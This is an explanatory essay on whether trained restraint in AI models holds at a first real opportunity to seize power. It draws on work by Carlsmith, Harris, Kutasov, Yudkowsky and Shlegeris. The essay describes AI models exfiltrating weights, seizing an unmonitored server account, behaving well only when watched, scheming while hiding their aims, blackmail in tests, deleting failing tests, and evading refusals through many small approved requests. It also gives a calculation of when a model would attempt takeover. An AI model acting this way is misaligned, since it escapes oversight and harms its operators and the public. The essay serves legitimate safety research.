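- A user argues persuasively that the model must copy its weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.
- A strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal isn't the one in its instructions.
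- The model realizes that it could influence the people around it to run the world in a way that nearly everyone would prefer.

He would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as setting and length. This has worked well in robotics, where Herd mentions a 2016 project that trained a flying robot only on simulated images. Varying the walls, lighting and furniture widely greatly improved its performance in the real world, because with enough variation the robot can treat real surroundings as another version of the simulation. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that wants control, unlike a flying robot, benefits from knowing that its surroundings are simulated.

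Even superficial variety seems to help language models. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to training conversations in which users make harmful requests. The tools were useless for the requests, but models trained on a mix that included these conversations improved somewhat faster on the blackmail-style tests.

Herd worries that his own proposal could amount to lying to the model. He imagines a model that learns to reason extremely well and seek power ruthlessly. As a final step, its developers train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Because it reasons so well, it might later examine the evidence about itself and decide that this conclusion was a mistake. He thinks the danger is greatest when the added training contradicts most of the model's other training. If the model has no strong arguments for any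 other goal, the same training could lead it to settle on the goal its developers want.

OpenAI's agents had earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of their environments. Scenarios in which an agent respects such limits would have competed with that experience.

A commenter on Herd's post said that Anthropic had apparently done much the same with Sonnet 4.5, and that this had increased the model's evaluation awareness. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired. He suspects that the examples were too few and too similar, so the model could learn to recognize that kind of scenario. More varied scenarios might prevent this, though another commenter noted that the strangest examples may also look the most fake.

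In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that varies the supervision, because developers' feedback is often flawed. They label each training example with a description of whoever judges it. When the model is in use, they give it a label for a better judge than any described in its training, hoping it will extend the pattern.

One test of this used sycophancy on simple sums. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is right. In training, the model could earn a reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and its size depended on how suggestible the judge was. When each training example was labeled with the judge's suggestibility and the label was set to 0% after training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed. The change to the new 0% label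 was also quite small, because for half of the training range, correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, then asked it for articles under the label "UNBIASED". The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels offset only part of the damage from the biased data.

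Using this method on the server agent would mean telling it that a perfect monitor checks everything it does. The agent would have evidence against this as soon as it noticed that its own system keeps the log. Worse, training a model to adjust its conduct to the quality of its judge could strengthen the rule that developers most want to avoid, "behave when someone can tell". Harris and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to improve behaviour while preserving hidden failures. Their experiments are small, and neither involves an agent or an opportunity to gain power.

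### Rehearsing the leap

With any of these substitutes, a developer still needs evidence that the response will carry over to a case that no one has tried. Carlsmith suggests practising this kind of step where failure is harmless. Suppose an AI has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Nobody would expect it to start worshipping the Flying Spaghetti Monster when it first met one. But it would have no motive to do so, whereas power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith therefore adds a temptation, a button that gives the AI more computing power and would help it with most of its tasks. The developer wants it to leave the button alone when it first meets a Dolphins fan, and can proceed as follows:

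1. Train the AI to do its tasks without the button, leaving fans of the Dolphins and of a few other teams (the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills) out of the training.
2. Introduce it to Jets, Patriots and Bills fans, and check that it leaves the button alone on the first try each time.
3. Ask whether Dolphins fans differ from the training cases in any way that those fans didn't.
4. If they don't, conclude that the AI will very probably leave the button alone with Dolphins fans too.

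The check is good evidence only if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. An AI that wanted to press the button with a Dolphins fan, and knew its developers could test it only with the others, would pass every time.

Even with an honest AI, most of the confidence comes from step 3. A standard formula for predicting from past successes alone, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the probability of another success after $k$ successes and no failures as

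$$P = \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

With three successful groups of fans, the formula gives 80%, and it would take 98 groups to reach 99%. We'd be far more confident than 80% about the Dolphins, because we know that football fans are much alike in every way that could affect the button. The formula itself assumes that the new case is like the old ones.

In Anthropic's work on advice, Kutasov and colleagues similarly kept the blackmail scenarios out of the new training data and used them to test whether good conduct carried over. A developer could train the server agent on spare permissions and hold out two sets of tests, first planted accounts on isolated machines and then larger networks with more at stake. Success at each step would be evidence about how the agent would behave at the next.

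However, all of these cases have to be safe, so they differ from a real opportunity in at least one way: the agent can't keep the power it takes. This may make no difference to an agent that doesn't want control, or that can't tell when an opportunity is real. But Carlsmith lists several ways in which it could matter. Power might corrupt an AI as it corrupts people, new options might expose a weakness in its restraint that earlier options didn't, or further reflection might lead it to strange conclusions. Developers can study mild versions of each, but they don't know whether those versions include the features that matter, or whether the list is complete.

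The step is even larger if the model becomes more capable at the same time. Carlsmith compares this to giving a kind and honest person an intelligence-enhancing drug just before giving them the chance to kill you and take your money. He recommends raising a model's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it thoroughly again before it gets any. He suspects that even this won't eliminate the step into the unknown entirely.

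## Does it follow that trained restraint will fail at the first real opportunity?

Some researchers think that no amount of practice on safe cases can make a model's restraint reliable, because having a real chance to take over is itself the new condition. *The Problem* (2025), an essay that Rob Bensinger and Mitchell Howe wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as one reason not to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Applied to trained restraint, the argument has five steps:

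| Step | Claim | What the claim is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Real opportunities to seize power can't safely appear in training. | Training |
| 2 | So no gradient update has shaped what the model does with one. | Training |
| 3 | Whatever training hasn't shaped depends on the model's other motives. | Training |
| 4 | Many motives favour taking power. | Motives, which matter here only if the model recognizes the opportunity |
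| 5 | So restraint will probably lapse at the first real opportunity, and developers may not get a second try. | Both |

The last claim doesn't follow from the others, mainly because steps 2 and 3 are stronger than the lack of direct training justifies. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that nobody will have seen the restraint hold in the case where it matters most.

No step in the argument requires an unfamiliar situation. A model can seize power on purpose only if it recognizes that it could, so the argument gets stronger the better the model understands its position. The argument applies well to the server agent but poorly to an agent facing the AI-devised contract system.

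### Conditions that nobody can rehearse

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Restraint that a model learned on safe inputs has to carry over to dangerous ones, because developers can't correct a failure there and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Carlsmith criticizes at length, use "Before" for the period when an AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone and "After" for the period when it could succeed if it tried.

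Each more powerful model requires its own leap. If ten leaps each had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%. They probably aren't independent, because, as Carlsmith points out, a first success is evidence that the method works, and a safe model could help prepare the next leap. But safe tests become scarcer as models improve, since a system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

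Carlsmith thinks the leap from safe cases to dangerous ones might not be so hard by itself, and he mentions the moon landing as a complex project that worked on its first safety-critical try. He thinks five further problems make the leap harder for AI. Developers may misjudge the model's behaviour even in safe cases, fail to produce good behaviour there, or lack the cases they would like to use. The model may also be working against them, and developers can't yet read its reasoning from its internal activity.

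In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter compares testing a superintelligence to testing a satellite. A crash test is good evidence about a car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the one tested. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put the parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity. The commenter then imagines a satellite whose test mode and launch mode run substantially different code, and a law that lets engineers test only the first and launch only the second. A superintelligence would be like this satellite because it would know whether its opportunity was real.

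The comparison depends on the two modes running different code. A model uses the same weights in a test and in a real situation, so its behaviour differs only as far as it depends on features that tell the two apart. That dependence seemed to be large in the blackmail tests on Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't have to be. An agent that leaves accounts alone because they belong to someone else has much the same reason to do so in a test as in a real situation.

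Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a similar objection in the same discussion. He grants that conditions in which mistakes are fatal differ from conditions in which they aren't, and that nobody can remove all the risk. But he says the two may be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. His example also partly supports the other side, since many American appliances would burn out on Australian mains voltage, and one relevant difference is enough to cause a failure. But an electrician can name that difference in advance, and anyone who argues that trained restraint will fail at the first real opportunity needs to do the same for models.

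Shlegeris suggests that deception could make trained restraint fail at the first real opportunity. If a model is working against its developers, whether they notice a problem depends closely on whether the model is ready to succeed. If the model isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect trouble at exactly the point where it could take over. He wants developers to make sure of this beforehand, which would make the leap to that point less frightening.

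### Many opportunities before the last one

Another reply is that there is no single day on which everything depends, because developers already use models for real work and give each generation longer tasks and more authority than the last. An agent might do an intern's work this year and later run a team of other agents. Developers would then only have to extrapolate from each deployment to a slightly larger one, many times in a row.

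This reply is quite strong in the server agent's case. The unmonitored account is a real opportunity to seize power, but only over one company. If the agent took it and somebody found out, the company would suffer, but every developer could learn from it. So the first real opportunity is unlikely to be the last, and step 5 combines two events that could be years apart.

People who give this reply also expect that any tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one generation of models to the next. They expect models with this tendency to sometimes act too early or get caught, because it would be strange for a model to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation, since the agents left a huge record and lost their access within days.

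Yudkowsky rejects the reply with a comparison of his own in the discussion of *The Problem*. He imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. What the city learns from the baby dragon has to work on the adult the first time, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either. Gradual growth gives the city more time to learn, but the city still can't fail with the adult dragon and start again.

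Even if the two sides agree on all of this, they could still disagree about how much developers can learn from the baby dragon. That depends largely on when models learn to hide their aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with an ability score of 50 can hide its aims reliably, and that one with a score of 100 could take over. Below 50, developers can study scheming models (those that hide their aims while they wait for a chance) because these models make mistakes. Between 50 and 100, developers see nothing wrong whether or not their methods have worked.

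If scheming first appears at 30, developers can practise dealing with it for a while. Shlegeris thinks they probably will get some practice, because he sees no reason why scheming should require as much ability as taking over the world, or why methods that prevent it should stop working just when a takeover becomes possible. If it first appears at 60, developers have no naturally occurring cases to practise on, and would have to build scheming models deliberately and hope these resemble the real ones.

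A model would also need a reason to wait. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, it loses its chance by waiting, so it may prefer a poor chance now, and failed attempts would warn everyone. But it could be willing to wait if it cared about its successors' success as much as its own. Nobody has shown that models would feel such loyalty to their successors, and the argument that they would wait silently for a long time depends on that loyalty or something similar.

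Even visible failures help only if developers fix the cause instead of teaching the model to hide it. Yudkowsky adds that failures aren't slowing developers down. When he wrote, a Claude Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code, and development had not halted worldwide. Those who expect many warnings think that if things go badly, it will be after many missed chances rather than one. They don't claim that people will heed the warnings.

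Yudkowsky also expects too many things to change at once. By the time a model can take over, it may be smarter than any human, and earlier models may have written it. He imagines 24 such changes. Developers notice early signs of 12, foresee another 6 and deliberately create those conditions, and miss the other 6. He concludes that if a third of their solutions then fail, everyone dies.

The chance that everyone dies depends on how many of the solutions have to work. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the change. If safety needs all six, the chance of success is about 9%, and if any one is enough, it is over 99%. Trained restraint could have this redundancy. A model might leave the account alone out of honesty, respect for its employer and habit, any one of which would be enough. But the calculation assumes that failures are unrelated, and a single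 discovery, such as learning that nobody keeps a log, could remove several of these reasons at once.

### Shaped but not checked

Updates on other cases can change the response, as they did in the worked example and in Anthropic's training on advice to users, so it is false that no update has shaped it. It is more accurate to say that no update has corrected the response, because nobody has been able to observe it.

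With this correction, a lack of training no longer directly implies a lack of restraint. The model's response to the account could range from firm restraint to restraint that depends on someone watching, since all of these are equally consistent with the training.

*The Problem* gives reasons to expect the worse end of this range. Training a tiger not to eat its trainer teaches it to associate certain actions with certain results, but doesn't give it any wish for the trainer to survive. A stronger desire, such as hunger, can override the association. A slightly smarter tiger wouldn't even need to be hungry, because it would see that killing the trainer would end the threat of the whip.

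The tiger comparison fits a model that has learned to behave when it could be caught, but it fits restraint in general less well, because a tiger has no concept of why it shouldn't eat people. A language model has been trained on many accounts of why people shouldn't take what isn't theirs, and further training can tie its restraint to those reasons as well as to punishment. The comparison doesn't show whether training does this in practice, which depends on the methods used.

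### Why anyone trusts Bob

Carlsmith trusts his friend Bob not to kill him, though Bob has never had the chance, so it is possible to trust an untested response. But that trust may rest on things a model doesn't offer.

Part of it comes from Bob's record. A close friend has had thousands of small chances to lie, steal or let someone down, including many when he thought nobody would find out. Developers can collect far more such evidence about a model. They can test it on a huge range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and repeat everything after each round of training. Carlsmith considers this a great advantage over studying people, and he expects AIs will soon undergo much more behavioural testing than even humans in positions of great trust. But the best evidence about Bob comes from occasions when he thought he was unobserved, and a model that has read about AI testing may seldom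 think it is unobserved.

We also know how other people behave. Most have been alone with a sleeping friend at some point, and very few of them have killed anyone. This is direct evidence about that situation, even though Bob hasn't been in it. There is no comparable population of models that had a real opportunity to take over, recognized it and left it alone. Smaller opportunities, like the one on the servers, could gradually provide similar evidence, as long as developers find out about the ones their models declined.

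Bob is also human, so Carlsmith can use his own mind to guess what would tempt Bob. A model learned its concepts from human writing, which helps, but Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be strange if we really understood them. That would make it harder for people to predict how those motives would apply in a new case, though it wouldn't in itself make them dangerous.

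Most people would also trust Bob less with a country than with their life. Many people whose friends thought well of them have behaved badly when offered lasting, unaccountable rule. Watching Bob play a board game wouldn't help much. *The Problem* points out that how a candidate uses power in a game, when they know you're watching, reveals little about how they would use real power. So Bob's example shows that untested restraint can deserve trust, but not that untested restraint about power does, even in humans.

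### Wanting power and taking it

Many motives probably do favour taking power, if the claim is about goals for the world. Control helps with most long-term goals, and the theorem on training-compatible goals gives one way to count them. But according to Carlsmith, the motives that matter most for safety are about actions. An agent could have goals that the servers would help with and still refuse to take the servers, because it won't do that kind of thing. Many people would benefit from a friend's money but never consider stealing it.

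A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of motive interact. Let $p$ be the chance of success as the model sees it, $G$ the value it puts on control, $F$ the loss if it fails, and $I$ its aversion to the act itself, whatever the result. The model makes the attempt if

$$pG - (1-p)F - I > 0$$

The table uses invented values, $G = 10$ and $F = 30$. In the last column, the model also expects to be replaced. It would give up 8 to avoid replacement, which only a successful attempt would prevent. The loss of 30 already includes being replaced.

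| Aversion to the act ($I$) | Attempts it if the chance of success is above | The same, if it expects to be replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 85% | 65% |
| 12 | never | 85% |

A model with no aversion, which holds back only from fear of failure, behaves exactly like the other two until success becomes fairly likely. If a developer's tests never seem to offer more than a 50% chance of success, all three models would show perfect restraint. As models become more capable, the fear of failure shrinks, and only the aversion is left to restrain them. This is a good reason to worry about the first real opportunity, since a model could pass every earlier test and then fail there without having changed.

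All three models will act at lower odds of success if they expect to be replaced. This helps developers with the two models whose aversion is weaker, which may now reveal themselves by acting when they are less likely to succeed. But the model that would never have acted will now act once its chance of success reaches 85%, so an aversion that is strong enough in ordinary conditions may not be strong enough under a threat.

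The calculation assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh aversion. Some people refuse without weighing the two. Bob doesn't compare Carlsmith's life with the size of his savings, because killing him isn't an option he considers. If training can produce refusals of this kind, the chance of success won't affect whether an AI refuses. Carlsmith prefers a design close to this, in which AIs follow instructions and reject rogue actions, and developers avoid giving them long-term goals beyond what their instructions imply.

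He admits that refusals can fail in another way. A model that still has some long-term goal may look for a route to it that its refusals don't cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. The server agent might leave the old administrator account alone but ask a busy manager to approve a long list of routine changes that together give it the same control. Each request would be permitted, so an aversion to unauthorized access might never apply.

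Still, restraint only has to hold in the dangerous situations a model meets, and developers have some influence over which those are. If an aversion failed in one dangerous situation in 10,000 and a model met a hundred such situations at random, the chance of a failure would be about 1%. A company that removes old accounts that a model could exploit reduces the number of situations it meets. But the situations may not arise at random. An agent looking for a way to gain control will tend to find the ones where its restraint is weakest, and so will people who want to misuse it.

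Evidence about what current models want is mixed. In Carlsmith's view, the power-seeking seen so far mostly serves easily understood goals, such as being helpful or finishing the task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a strange long-term goal, but warns that this could change fast. He also says some models may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. Such a model could want the servers without having any stranger goal.

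### What each side would have to show

People who expect restraint to fail would have to name a difference between the last survivable opportunity and the first fatal one, and show that it matters to the model's motives. A higher chance of success is a good candidate. They could look for a model that takes small, real opportunities only when the odds are good, even though its internal activity shows that it recognizes them equally well when the odds are poor. Without such a result, they have shown that the conditions differ, but not that the model would respond differently.

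People who expect restraint to hold would have to show that a model stays just as restrained as its apparent chance of seizing power approaches certainty, when it believes the situation is real and unobserved. They would also need some reason, beyond good test scores, to think that a tendency to scheme would be visible before models could hide it, and that training had removed it.

The people who make the second case aren't very confident in it. One critic in the discussion of *The Problem*, who thinks the essay gives too little weight to a period with roughly human-level AI, still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. Another thinks there is about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of contexts, models won't scheme until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. Carlsmith, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, calls it extremely dangerous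 to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power, and would want to stop doing so as soon as possible.
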